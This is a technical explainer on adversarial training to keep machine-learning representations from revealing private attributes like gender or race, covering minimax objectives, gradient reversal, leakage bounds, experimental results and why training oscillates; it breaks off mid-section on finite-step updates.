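# Adversarial training against inference attacks: why it is slow and unstable

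## How a defender trains against an inference attacker

Adversarial training against inference attacks trains a machine-learning model so that its internal numbers reveal as little as possible about chosen private facts. The developer trains two neural networks side by side. One does the useful work, such as recommending films or recognising faces. The other acts as an attacker, learning to infer the private fact (a person's gender, say) from what the useful network computes. Training then adjusts the useful network so that it keeps doing its job while the attacker's guesses get worse. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival defence for recommender systems, criticises this process as unstable and says it often has difficulty converging.

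A recommender system can reveal a user's gender even when gender is not an input, which is one reason a defender might train against an inference attacker. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) studied MultVAE, a recommender whose only input is the list of items a person has watched or played. MultVAE compresses that list into a short vector of numbers, then expands the vector into a ranking of items the person may like. They froze the trained model and trained a small separate network to guess each user's gender from the vector. On MovieLens-1M, which has about a million film ratings from 6,040 users, this network reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 (the average of the hit rates on women and men, where random guessing scores 0.5). On music-listening records from 19,972 users, it reached 0.72.

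Taste correlates with gender, so a model that learns users' tastes picks up the correlation even without gender labels. An outsider can exploit this with little effort. In the usual attack, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the attacker finds some users who have disclosed the private attribute, trains a classifier on their vectors, and runs it on everyone else's.

When Ganhör's team added adversarial training, the two figures fell to 0.57 and 0.61, which is much lower but still above chance. Ranking quality on the film data also fell, from 0.621 to 0.593 on NDCG, a standard score that rewards putting relevant items near the top. Not all of that drop can be attributed to the defence, because the undefended model scored only 0.591 when the team took it from the last pass of training instead of its best one, and the defended model also came from near the end of training.

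From here on, the user's vector is the *representation* (people who build recommenders usually say "embedding"), and the network that computes it is the *encoder*. Gender is the *sensitive attribute*, the fact the representation should not reveal. *Utility* is how well the representation still serves its intended task. *Leakage* is the information about the sensitive attribute that remains in what the model's owner releases. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives an example of leakage: someone enrols their face in an access-control system, which stores a vector to recognise them, and that vector may also contain information about their age, which they never agreed to share.

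The *training attacker* is the network that learns alongside the encoder. A *fresh attacker* starts training from scratch after the encoder has stopped changing. All the accuracies above come from fresh attackers.

### What an attacker can infer

The representations that companies share with outside service providers can reveal the data behind them, though many people assume that a few hundred uninterpretable numbers are private by nature. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) took vectors that six language models had computed from film plot descriptions and compared them with vectors of machine-written descriptions of 1,000 candidate films. The attack needed no trained network, only cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors. The mean reciprocal rank of the right film was between 0.70 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the right film always ranked first.

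Following an earlier taxonomy by Song and Raghunathan, Beková and Alves list three things that attackers typically want from a representation:

- *Attribute inference* predicts a sensitive attribute, as in the gender example.
- *Membership inference* decides whether a given record was in the model's training data. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, a survey of more than 200 works, give the case of a firm that queries a competitor's model to find out which customers they have in common.
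- A *reconstruction attack* recovers the original input, such as a face photograph or a sentence, from its representation.

Papers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. Wu and colleagues point out that some use "model inversion" for attribute inference and others for reconstruction. "Property inference" can mean inferring a fact about one person or about the whole training set, such as its ratio of men to women. Most of what follows concerns attribute inference, because researchers worked out the basic game for that attack. The membership version has the same structure, but the attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data.

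### The objective

Three networks take part. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $E(x)$. A task head $T$ reads the representation and predicts the useful label $y$. The training attacker $A$ reads the same representation and predicts the sensitive attribute $s$. Averaging over the training data, the defender solves

$$\min_{E,\,T}\; L_{\text{task}}\big(T(E(x)),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\, L_{\text{att}}\big(A(E(x)),\,s\big)$$

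while the attacker solves

$$\min_{A}\; L_{\text{att}}\big(A(E(x)),\,s\big).$$

$L_{\text{att}}$ is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the attacker gave to the true answer. An attacker that always gives each value of a two-valued attribute a probability of 1/2 has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. One that is nearly always right, and confident about it, has a loss close to zero. The attacker is trained to lower this loss and the encoder is trained to raise it. A problem where one player minimises the quantity that the other maximises is called a *minimax game*. The task head is trained only to do its task.

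The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra task loss the defender accepts for each unit of reduction in leakage. Suppose the useful label and the sensitive attribute are the same, and the task head and the attacker predict it equally well. Both then have the same loss $L$, and the defender's objective is $(1-\lambda)L$. The best encoder keeps the attribute if $\lambda$ is below 1 and destroys it if $\lambda$ is above 1, and no $\lambda$ favors a compromise. Real tasks overlap only partly with the sensitive attribute, so a compromise usually exists.

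Without the task term, the defender could win trivially with an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input. The attacker could infer nothing about the input from that vector, but the vector would also be useless for the task. This failure is called *collapse*.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, set up this game on two datasets. On the Adult census dataset (45,222 people), the task was to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute was gender. On the Diabetes dataset (about 100,000 hospital records), the task was to predict readmission, and the sensitive attribute was race. Their main concern was fairness, since a decision based on a representation with no trace of gender cannot favour one gender over the other. They also included an optional fourth network, absent from the objective above, that rebuilds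 the input from the representation. This helps when the defender does not yet know what the representation will be used for. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber in 1991, who used predictors as adversaries to make the components of a representation independent of one another.

Jihun Hamm reached nearly the same objective from the privacy side in *Preserving Privacy of Continuous High-dimensional Data with Minimax Filters* (2015). The paper describes a game between people who filter their data with an encoder before releasing it, a cooperative analyst who learns a task from the filtered data, and an adversary who tries to identify the people. The fuller version, *Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2017), puts the weight on utility instead of privacy, which amounts to setting $\lambda = 1/\rho$ for his constant $\rho$. Hamm specifies more explicitly than most that the encoder has to beat the most capable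 adversary within a chosen family of classifiers. A defender can't enumerate that family, so the training attacker stands in for it. Roy and Boddeti call this attacker a proxy for an unknown adversary.

### One round of training

To follow the objective exactly, the defender would have to find the best possible attacker for the current encoder, adjust the encoder slightly, and repeat both steps for thousands of rounds. Nobody does this with a large network, and two shortcuts are common instead.

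The older one is to alternate. A round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of records and run them through the encoder, holding the encoder fixed. The attacker guesses the sensitive attribute for each record. Adjust the attacker's weights to lower $L_{\text{att}}$.
2. Repeat step 1 on new batches until the attacker has had $k$ updates. These are the *inner steps*.
3. Take another batch and hold the attacker fixed. Compute the task loss and the attacker's loss. Adjust the task head to lower the task loss, and adjust the encoder to lower the task loss minus $\lambda$ times the attacker's loss.

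The attacker doesn't learn in step 3, but it is still needed to train the encoder. The error signal passes backwards through the attacker to the encoder and indicates which changes to the representation would make the attacker's guesses worse.

For example, suppose that for one weight in the encoder, the task loss has a gradient of 0.3 and the attacker's loss has a gradient of 0.4. Gradient descent on the task loss alone would lower the weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined gradient is $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, so the weight still goes down, but more slowly. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is $-0.1$, so the weight goes up, which increases the task loss. Every weight in the encoder is updated this way at every step, and the attacker's gradient changes whenever the attacker does.

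By default, Edwards and Storkey alternated strictly, training the attacker on one batch and everything else on the next. They called this a heuristic because, although the solution of the game is a fixed point of the procedure, they had no formal guarantee that training would reach it. Hamm's algorithm follows the literal definition of the game more closely, solving for the attacker and the task head, at least approximately, before each change to the filter.

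The other shortcut is *gradient reversal*, from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They inserted a layer between the encoder and the attacker that has no weights of its own. On the forward pass it copies its input. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$:

$$R_\lambda(z) = z, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dz} = -\lambda I.$$

A round now has only one part. A batch goes through the encoder, and the representation goes to both the task head and the attacker. The program adds the two losses and runs ordinary backpropagation once. The attacker sits above the reversal layer, so it receives its true gradient and gets better at guessing. The encoder sits below the layer and receives the attacker's gradient with the sign flipped, so the same pass moves it toward representations that make the attacker do worse. $\lambda$ scales only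 the gradient that reaches the encoder, so turning it down doesn't slow the attacker's learning.

Any deep-learning package can run gradient reversal with its standard optimiser, which probably explains much of its popularity. It also removes the need to tune $k$, since the attacker gets one update for each update of the encoder. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) reports that, in a related game for labelling street scenes and other images pixel by pixel, training with gradient reversal was faster than training with three alternating steps and reached the same level of performance. Performance there means task accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether one attacker update per round is enough when the aim is to hide something.

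Ganin and Lempitsky used adversarial training for domain adaptation rather than privacy. In domain adaptation, a developer has labelled examples of one kind (plain handwritten digits) and wants a classifier that works on another kind (the same digits over patches of colour photographs). The "attacker" predicted which kind an image belonged to, and an encoder that defeated it had learned features common to both. On that pair of datasets, accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.81. The same method becomes a privacy defence if the attacker predicts gender instead of dataset, which is how Ganhör's team used it.

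Because an untrained attacker sends the encoder noise, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1. They used the curve $\lambda_p = 2/(1+e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed, so $\lambda$ was about 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 by the halfway point.

### How the game differs from a GAN

People often describe this set-up as "a GAN for privacy", and the family resemblance is real. A generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, also trains two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $n$ into, say, an image. A discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. They play

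$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(n))\big)\big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In the ideal solution, the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every image. Inner steps also come from this paper. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so they gave it $k$ steps per generator step. In their experiments they chose $k=1$ because it required the least computation.

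The training attacker corresponds to the discriminator in a GAN, and the encoder to the generator. In a GAN, however, the discriminator compares generated images with real ones, and the real ones give the generator a fixed target. In the privacy game, the attacker compares the representations of women with those of men, and the encoder produces both, so neither is fixed. The encoder can move the women's vectors toward the men's, move the men's toward the women's, or move both somewhere new.

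GAN practitioners usually train the generator with swapped labels, pushing it toward outputs that the discriminator will call real, because this gives a stronger signal early in training. Suppose a privacy defender does the same and pushes the encoder until the attacker labels the women "male" and the men "female". The two groups have traded places but are exactly as easy to tell apart as before, so the attacker only has to flip the sign of its answer. The encoder then pushes back the other way, and the pair oscillates. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem.

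The objective with $-\lambda L_{\text{att}}$ allows the same manoeuvre, because an attacker that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that is undecided, and the defender wants it undecided. Tzeng and colleagues avoided the problem in their own setting by restoring the stationary target. They trained one encoder on the labelled domain, froze it, and trained a second encoder to map the other domain onto it. A privacy defender can't easily use this method, because running one encoder for women and another for men requires knowing each user's gender first.

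"Adversarial training" more commonly means training a classifier on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make the classifier fail. For each training input $x$, the developer searches for a small change $\delta$, within a fixed size limit, that raises the classifier's loss as far as possible, and then trains the classifier to answer correctly on $x + \delta$. This is also a minimax problem, but the inner search covers changes to one input, often takes only a few gradient steps, and typically starts afresh for the next input. The developer therefore doesn't have to keep the classifier in balance with an attacker network that learns from round to round. This kind of training also aims to protect the classifier against tampering rather than to protect privacy, so the classifier may still leak private information about its users.

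### When the attacker is a decoder

Everything so far assumes that the defender can name the sensitive attribute and has labels for it. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations* (Xiao, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption by defending against reconstruction. The attacker uses a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct a photograph of a face from its representation. The paper assumes that the attacker can't see the encoder's weights but can query it without limit, and so can train the decoder on any number of its own photographs paired with their representations.

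The decoder's training can combine three losses. A pixel loss measures the squared difference between the redrawn image and the original. A perceptual loss measures the same kind of difference between the features that VGG, a pretrained image-recognition network, computes from the two images, so it penalises images that look wrong even where the pixels are close. With a GAN loss, a discriminator learns to tell redrawn faces from real photographs, and the decoder learns to produce faces that the discriminator classifies as real. Adding this loss creates a complete GAN on the attacker's side, with the decoder as its generator, inside the larger game against the encoder.

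The encoder's objective is the task loss minus $\lambda_1$ times the pixel loss minus $\lambda_2$ times the perceptual loss. The updates alternate. First the decoder and its discriminator train on 40,000 "public" face images while the encoder stays fixed. Then the encoder and the task head train on 160,000 "private" ones while the decoder stays fixed.

The task in the main experiment was to predict 40 facial attributes, such as whether the person is smiling or wears glasses. The defence used only the pixel loss, while the final attack used both the pixel and GAN losses. Task performance fell slightly under the defence, from 0.641 to 0.612 on a correlation score where 1 is perfect. A face-verification network's similarity score for the original and redrawn faces fell from 0.585 to 0.513. In a separate attack that targeted the identity features directly, without redrawing the face, similarity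 fell more, from 0.835 to 0.574. But SSIM, a standard measure of how closely two images match in structure, rose from 0.240 to 0.277. Whether the defence worked against this attacker therefore depends partly on which measure of likeness one trusts, a difficulty that doesn't arise when the attacker only guesses a label.

In the same experiments, Xiao and colleagues also trained an encoder to predict only smiling, with no adversary. Its face similarity under the same kind of attack was 0.460, lower than the 0.513 that adversarial training achieved for the 40-attribute encoder. Adding the adversary to the smile-only encoder reduced the similarity further, to 0.424.

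## What a solved game would guarantee

If a developer could train both networks perfectly, the attacker's loss would measure exactly how much information about the sensitive attribute the representation contains. The developer could also derive a minimum error rate for any attacker, and a minimum error for the task head when the attribute stays hidden. Real training falls short of this, but developers can use the ideal case to judge how far to trust a measured result.

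### The attacker's loss as a measure of leakage

Let $S$ be the sensitive attribute of a randomly chosen person, $Y$ the useful label and $Z = E(X)$ the representation. Before seeing $Z$, an attacker's uncertainty about $S$ is the entropy $H(S)$. For an attribute with two values, one of which has probability $p$, this is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit for an even split and less for an uneven one. (With logarithms to base 2, the undecided attacker's loss of 0.69 becomes exactly 1 bit.) The average uncertainty that remains after seeing $Z$ is the conditional entropy $H(S|Z)$. The difference, $I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S|Z)$, is the *mutual information* between the two, and it is zero only if $S$ and $Z$ are independent. It is the natural measure of leakage.

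The attacker's loss connects to this quantity in one step. Suppose that among people with a particular representation, a fraction $p$ have $S=1$, and the attacker assigns that answer a probability $q$. Its expected cross-entropy is

$$-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q) \;=\; h(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the attacker's probability is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Averaging over all representations gives

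$$L_{\text{att}} = H(S|Z) + \text{average KL gap}.$$

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) proved in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* that the best possible attacker's loss is $H(S|Z)$, with no gap. Subtracting that loss from $H(S)$ gives the leakage. The encoder can't change $H(S)$, which depends only on the population, so raising a perfect attacker's loss is the same as removing information.

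Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, derived the same result and noted a special case. If the attribute splits the population evenly, the leakage equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' representations. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of $Z$ in the two groups, and $M$ their average. Then

$$I(S;Z) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|M).$$

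The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups' representations is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 bit if they never overlap. A GAN's generator minimises the same divergence, between real and generated images, if the discriminator is ideal.

Suppose an attribute is evenly split and an encoder outputs a single bit that matches it 80% of the time in both groups. The remaining uncertainty about the attribute is $h(0.8) \approx 0.72$ bits, so the leakage is about 0.28 bits. The best attacker reads the bit, assigns that answer a probability of 0.8, and is right 80% of the time. Measuring leakage in bits can mislead, since about 0.28 bits is enough to raise an attacker's accuracy from 50% to 80%.

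### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Now suppose the developer stops training the attacker early. It has learned which answer the bit favours but gives that answer a probability of only 0.53. Its loss is 0.95 bits, which suggests a leakage of 0.05 bits, less than a fifth of the true figure. The KL gap accounts for the other 0.23 bits. (This attacker already guesses right 80% of the time, so its accuracy would expose the problem. An attacker that had missed the pattern altogether would look harmless on both measures.)

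Since the KL gap is never negative, $H(S) - L_{\text{att}}$ is at most the true leakage for every attacker. The loss has to be measured on a large set of records the attacker didn't train on, because an attacker that has memorised its training records can look better than it is.

Someone attacking a released model needs only a lower bound on leakage, because one successful attack proves that the model leaks. A defender needs an upper bound, which the training attacker doesn't provide. The encoder's training makes this worse. The encoder can raise $L_{\text{att}}$ by raising $H(S|Z)$, which removes information, or by widening the KL gap, which only leaves this particular attacker with the wrong probabilities. Its gradient rewards both without distinguishing between them. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL gap to explain why several defences that beat their training attackers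 leaked far more to new ones.

The task half of the game is safer. The task head's loss is $H(Y|Z)$ plus a gap of its own, so a badly trained task head can only make the representation look less useful than it is.

Some defences start from an upper bound on leakage instead, but they still depend on an attacker. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*. They estimate the bound using an auxiliary network that predicts the attribute from the representation, train that network with ordinary cross-entropy, and describe the result as a game between an adversary and a defender. The estimate is unreliable if the network predicts the attribute poorly.

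Under some conditions a limited attacker's failure does imply that stronger attackers would fail. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (2019) works through a case in which a linear classifier may rely on a direction in the data that carries the sensitive attribute. Let $\mu$ be the overlap between the two directions, from 0 to 1. The attacker's squared loss is 1 if it has nothing to learn. The limited attacker's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

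$$2(1+3\mu)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{36\mu^2}{k}+\frac{24\mu}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of records it learns from, $k$ measures how expressive it is, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With $n = 100{,}000$, $k = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.05 at $\mu=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\mu=1$. So the limited attacker's failure is convincing only if the overlap is already known to be small, which is more or less what the defender wanted to find out.

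### A guarantee against every attacker

Cross-entropy depends on how confident the attacker is, but the person whose data leaks cares about whether the guess is right. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the *attribute inference advantage*:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \max_{\text{attackers}}\big|\Pr(\text{guess }1\mid S=1)-\Pr(\text{guess }1\mid S=0)\big|.$$

The advantage is 0 if no attacker can do better than chance and 1 if some attacker is always right. In the one-bit example it is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. An attacker that does at least as well as chance has a balanced accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{Adv})/2$, where Adv is that attacker's own advantage. The fresh attackers that Ganhör's team trained on film ratings therefore had an advantage of 0.42 before the defence and 0.14 after.

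Plain accuracy is harder to interpret. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use model explanations, attribute-inference accuracy has to be compared with what an attacker could achieve by guessing the most common class and by using proxy features. In the Adult census data, 30,527 of the 45,222 people are men, so always guessing "male" is right 67.5% of the time. If the attacker also learns each person's true income bracket, the best guess is still "male" for everyone, because men make up 85% of those earning over $50,000 and 62% of the rest. Accuracy stays at 67.5%, but the advantage is about 0.20, so an attacker's accuracy can equal the baseline even when the representation leaks information about the attribute.

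The worst-case guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove has three premises:

1. The attacker can use any method and has unlimited capacity.
2. Apart from the representation, the attacker has no information that depends on the person's attribute. An attacker who also knows the person's first name breaks this premise if the attribute is gender.
3. $H^*$ is the true value of $H(S|Z)$, as the best possible attacker would find it.

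For a two-valued attribute, the attacker's error rate is then at least $H^*/(2\log_2(6/H^*))$.

The proof starts from the fact that the attacker computes its guess from $Z$. The guess therefore can't carry more information about $S$ than $Z$ does, so at least $H^*$ bits of uncertainty about $S$ remain after seeing it. Anyone who knew both the guess and whether it was right would know $S$, so the remaining uncertainty is at most $h(e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. This gives $h(e) \ge H^*$. The published formula then replaces the inverse of $h$ with a simpler, smaller expression.

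That simplification makes the bound much weaker. In the one-bit example, $h(e)\ge 0.72$ gives an error rate of at least 20%, which is exactly right, while the simpler formula gives 12%. Even if the representation leaks nothing about an evenly split attribute, the simpler formula guarantees an error rate of only 19%, when the true figure is 50%. A defender who knew $H^*$ would do better to use $h(e)\ge H^*$ directly.

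Nobody knows $H^*$ for a real encoder, however. Zhao and colleagues couldn't be sure of finding the optimum, so they computed their guarantees from the loss of the best adversary their algorithm found. That loss is at least as high as the true $H(S|Z)$, so the guaranteed error rate can be too high. With the undertrained attacker's loss of 0.95 bits, $h(e)\ge0.95$ would imply an error rate of at least 37%, but the best attacker is wrong only 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem as an upper limit on the attacker's accuracy, which also depends on the true $H(S|Z)$.

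### What hiding the attribute costs the task

If the useful label is more common in one group than the other, hiding the group forces some errors. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have $Y=1$, and the representation leaks nothing about the group. The task head receives the same distribution of representations for both groups, so it predicts 1 at the same rate $r$ in each. Group 1's error rate is at least $|0.7-r|$ and group 0's is at least $|r-0.3|$. For any $r$, the two error rates add up to at least 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more.

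Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a general version that allows for some leakage:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \big|\Pr(Y=1\mid S=0)-\Pr(Y=1\mid S=1)\big| - \mathrm{Adv}.$$

An attacker could use the task head's prediction as its guess about the group, so the rate at which the task head predicts 1 can't differ between the two groups by more than Adv. In each group, the prediction rate can't differ from the true rate by more than that group's error rate. If Adv is 0.1, the forced errors in the example fall from 0.4 to 0.3, and if Adv is 0.4, they disappear.

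Zhao and colleagues give a version for privacy that uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d$, the square root of the divergence, between the two groups' labels. If Adv is at most $d^2$, the errors add up to at least $\frac12(d-\sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}})^2$. For rates of 0.7 and 0.3, $d^2$ is about 0.12, so the bound is only 0.06 at zero leakage and nearly zero at an advantage of 0.1. Both bounds are correct, but the first is much more useful here.

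Neither bound depends on how large the groups are, so a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If group 0 is a tenth of the population, the task head could predict 1 for 70% of each group, make no errors in group 1, and get 40% of group 0 wrong. Its overall error rate would be 4%.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, measure the same conflict in bits. They assume that the input determines both the label and the attribute. A representation with zero leakage can then carry at most $H(Y)-\Delta H(S)$ bits of information about the label, where $\Delta$ is the difference in base rates. For groups of equal size with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the limit is $1-0.4=0.6$ bits.

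An encoder can reach this figure by sorting people into three codes. Out of every 100 people in each group, it correctly labels 30 as "yes" and 30 as "no", and gives the remaining 40 the code "undecided". Each code is equally common in both groups, so the codes reveal nothing about which group a person belongs to. The undecided people are all yeses in one group and all noes in the other, and the encoding loses one bit of label information for each of them.

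At the other extreme, a representation that preserves all the information about the label leaks at least $I(S;Y)$. In the example that is 0.12 bits, enough for an attacker to guess the group correctly 70% of the time. A developer can get any tradeoff in between by choosing at random between the two encoders, such as 0.8 bits of label information with 0.06 bits of leakage.

Other defenses share this kind of limit. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) proves that no mechanism can stop an attacker from inferring a sensitive fact from correlated information the attacker already sees. For instance, if job titles strongly predict salaries, someone who can see a job title can estimate the salary however private the model is.

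### What the experiments measured

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on the Adult data and on a set of about 23,700 face photographs, running each experiment ten times. The table gives their Adult results for three adversarial methods, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method adds a term that rewards the encoder for making the attacker's predictions uncertain.

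| Method | Income accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Alternating updates, λ = 1 | 84.8% | 66.3% |
| Alternating updates, λ = 5 | 84.6% | 67.4% |
| Gradient reversal, λ = 1 | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| Gradient reversal, λ = 5 | 83.9% | 67.6% |
| Maximum entropy, λ = 1 | 84.1% | 69.0% |
| Maximum entropy, λ = 5 | 78.9% | 57.0% |

Alternating updates and gradient reversal cut the gender attacker's accuracy to about the 67.5% baseline and lowered income accuracy by about one point or less. With age as the sensitive attribute, alternating updates at λ = 1 cut the attacker's accuracy from 71.9% to 54.2%, close to the 54.6% baseline, without lowering income accuracy. These are good results, but they don't show that leakage was near zero, because even a representation that revealed everyone's income bracket could leave the gender attacker's accuracy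 at 67.5%.

The last row is probably a failure in which some runs collapsed, even though it appears to show the strongest privacy in the table. An attacker that always answered "male" would score 67.5%, so this attacker, at 57.0%, did worse than a constant guess. The standard deviation across runs was 16.8 points. Seven runs in which the attacker always answered "male" and three in which it always answered "female" would produce almost exactly this average and spread. Income accuracy had also fallen most of the way to 75.2%, the score for predicting "under $50,000" for everyone.

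Zhang and colleagues report a clearer loss of task accuracy on a dataset of loan applications, where the sensitive attribute was race and guessing alone is right 70% of the time. As they increased the weight on privacy, the attacker's accuracy fell from 92% to 71%, and accuracy on the loan task fell from 74% to 66%. They also trained the encoder to resist adversarial examples and changed the weight on that goal at the same time, so privacy may not account for the whole drop in loan accuracy.

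### Three reasons for a disappointing result

A defence can lose too much accuracy or leak too much because the task and the attribute really conflict, because the attacker was too weak to measure the leakage, or because training never reached the solution of the game. Each cause calls for a different response.

A real conflict between hiding an attribute and predicting the label is the only problem that a better method can't fix, and a developer can estimate it from the labels before training. In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, so hiding gender perfectly means the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.197. In Zhao and Gordon's undefended network, the error rates already added up to 0.275 because income is hard to predict, so the bound alone doesn't require any further loss of accuracy.

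The defended networks lost accuracy. At a weight of 5 on the adversary's loss, the total error rose to 0.295, while the gap between the rates at which the network predicted a high income for men and for women shrank from 0.189 to 0.032. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap only to 0.028 but increased the total error to 0.360. The stronger setting may have removed more from the representation than this gap measures, but the theorem doesn't explain the increase in error.

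Other evidence also suggests that methods fall short of what is possible. On the same data, Zhao, Dan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced leakage from 0.092 to 0.068 bits and information about income from 0.216 to 0.202 bits. Their theoretical ceiling on information about income at zero leakage was 0.628 bits. Much of that gap probably arises because the ceiling assumes that the input determines income, which a census record doesn't. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) instead estimated the achievable trade-off from data. They evaluated fair-representation methods and representations from over 1,000 pretrained models, and found most of them far from the estimated trade-off.

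A weak attacker makes a defence look better than it is until someone trains a stronger one. The remedy is to train larger attackers from scratch, and for longer, until their held-out loss stops falling. The result is still a lower bound on leakage, but a more informative one.

When training fails to reach the solution, results tend to vary widely between runs, as in the last row of the table, or get worse on both measures when a setting changes. Training can fail even if the task and the attribute barely conflict and the attacker is large enough, because two networks that keep reacting to each other can circle the solution without settling on it.

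## Why gradient training circles instead of settling

Circling happens even when each side controls a single number and there is no noise. That game is small enough to work through by hand.

### The smallest privacy game

Let each person's sensitive attribute $a$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let it be the encoder's only input. The encoder has one weight, $w$, and outputs $z=wa$. The attacker also has one weight, $v$, and assigns probability $1/(1+e^{-vz})$ to the answer $+1$. We call $vz$ the attacker's *logit*. A logit far above zero means a confident $+1$, and one far below zero means a confident $-1$. There is no task, so the encoder can output zero for everyone without penalty.

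The attacker's payoff is its cross-entropy loss with the sign flipped, which comes out the same for both values of $a$:

$$f(w,v) = -\log\big(1+e^{-vw}\big).$$

The attacker adjusts $v$ to raise this payoff and the encoder adjusts $w$ to lower it. The solution is $w=v=0$, where every representation is zero and the attacker gives both answers a probability of ½. Close to that point,

$$f(w,v) \approx -\log 2 + \tfrac12\, wv - \tfrac18\,(wv)^2,$$

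and the last term is negligible because $wv$ is small. What remains is linear in the product $wv$. Its slope in $w$ is $v/2$ and its slope in $v$ is $w/2$, so each player's gradient depends only on where the other player is. An encoder that has reached $w=0$ has hidden the attribute perfectly, but it still gets pushed away unless $v$ happens to be zero too. When a single network minimises a loss, by contrast, the gradient fades as the network approaches the minimum.

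Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a GAN with the same payoff, apart from a constant. In their "Dirac-GAN", the real data is a single point at zero, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator multiplies its input by one weight. They proved that with infinitely small steps the two weights travel round a circle forever. In the linear version, the payoff without the constant and the factor of ½ is $wv$. Then $w$ changes at a rate of $-v$ and $v$ at a rate of $w$, so $w^2+v^2$ stays constant because its rate of change is $-2wv+2vw=0$.

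### Once round the circle

One such circle passes through $w=v=1$, where the attacker is usually right and its loss is 0.31. The encoder lowers $w$, and the attacker keeps raising $v$ because $w$ is still positive. When $w$ reaches zero, $v$ is at its maximum of 1.41. The encoder's gradient is then at its largest, so $w$ keeps falling and becomes negative.

The encoder now outputs the attribute with its sign reversed. The attacker still predicts $+1$ when $z$ is positive, so its predictions are wrong with high confidence, and its loss peaks at 1.31. Its updates lower $v$ until $v$ is also negative and the predictions are correct again. The encoder's updates then raise $w$, and the second half of the orbit mirrors the first.

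So for half of each orbit the two groups have simply traded places, the problem Tzeng and colleagues warned about, and an attacker can undo it by flipping the sign of $v$. In this game $z$ gives the attribute away completely at every point on the circle except the two where $w=0$. (If $z$ also contained some random noise, the leakage would fall smoothly as $w$ shrank.)

The attacker's loss is a poor measure of how much the encoder reveals. Four times per orbit, it equals 0.69, the value when the attacker outputs a probability of one half. At two of those points, $w=0$. At the other two, $v=0$ and $w$ is farthest from zero, so a developer who stopped training because the loss was near 0.69 could release the encoder when it reveals the most.

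### Taking finite steps

Real training moves in finite steps, and how the two players take turns affects the result. The examples below use the linear payoff $wv$, a step size of 0.1 and a starting point of $(w,v)=(1,1)$, where the squared distance from the solution is 2.

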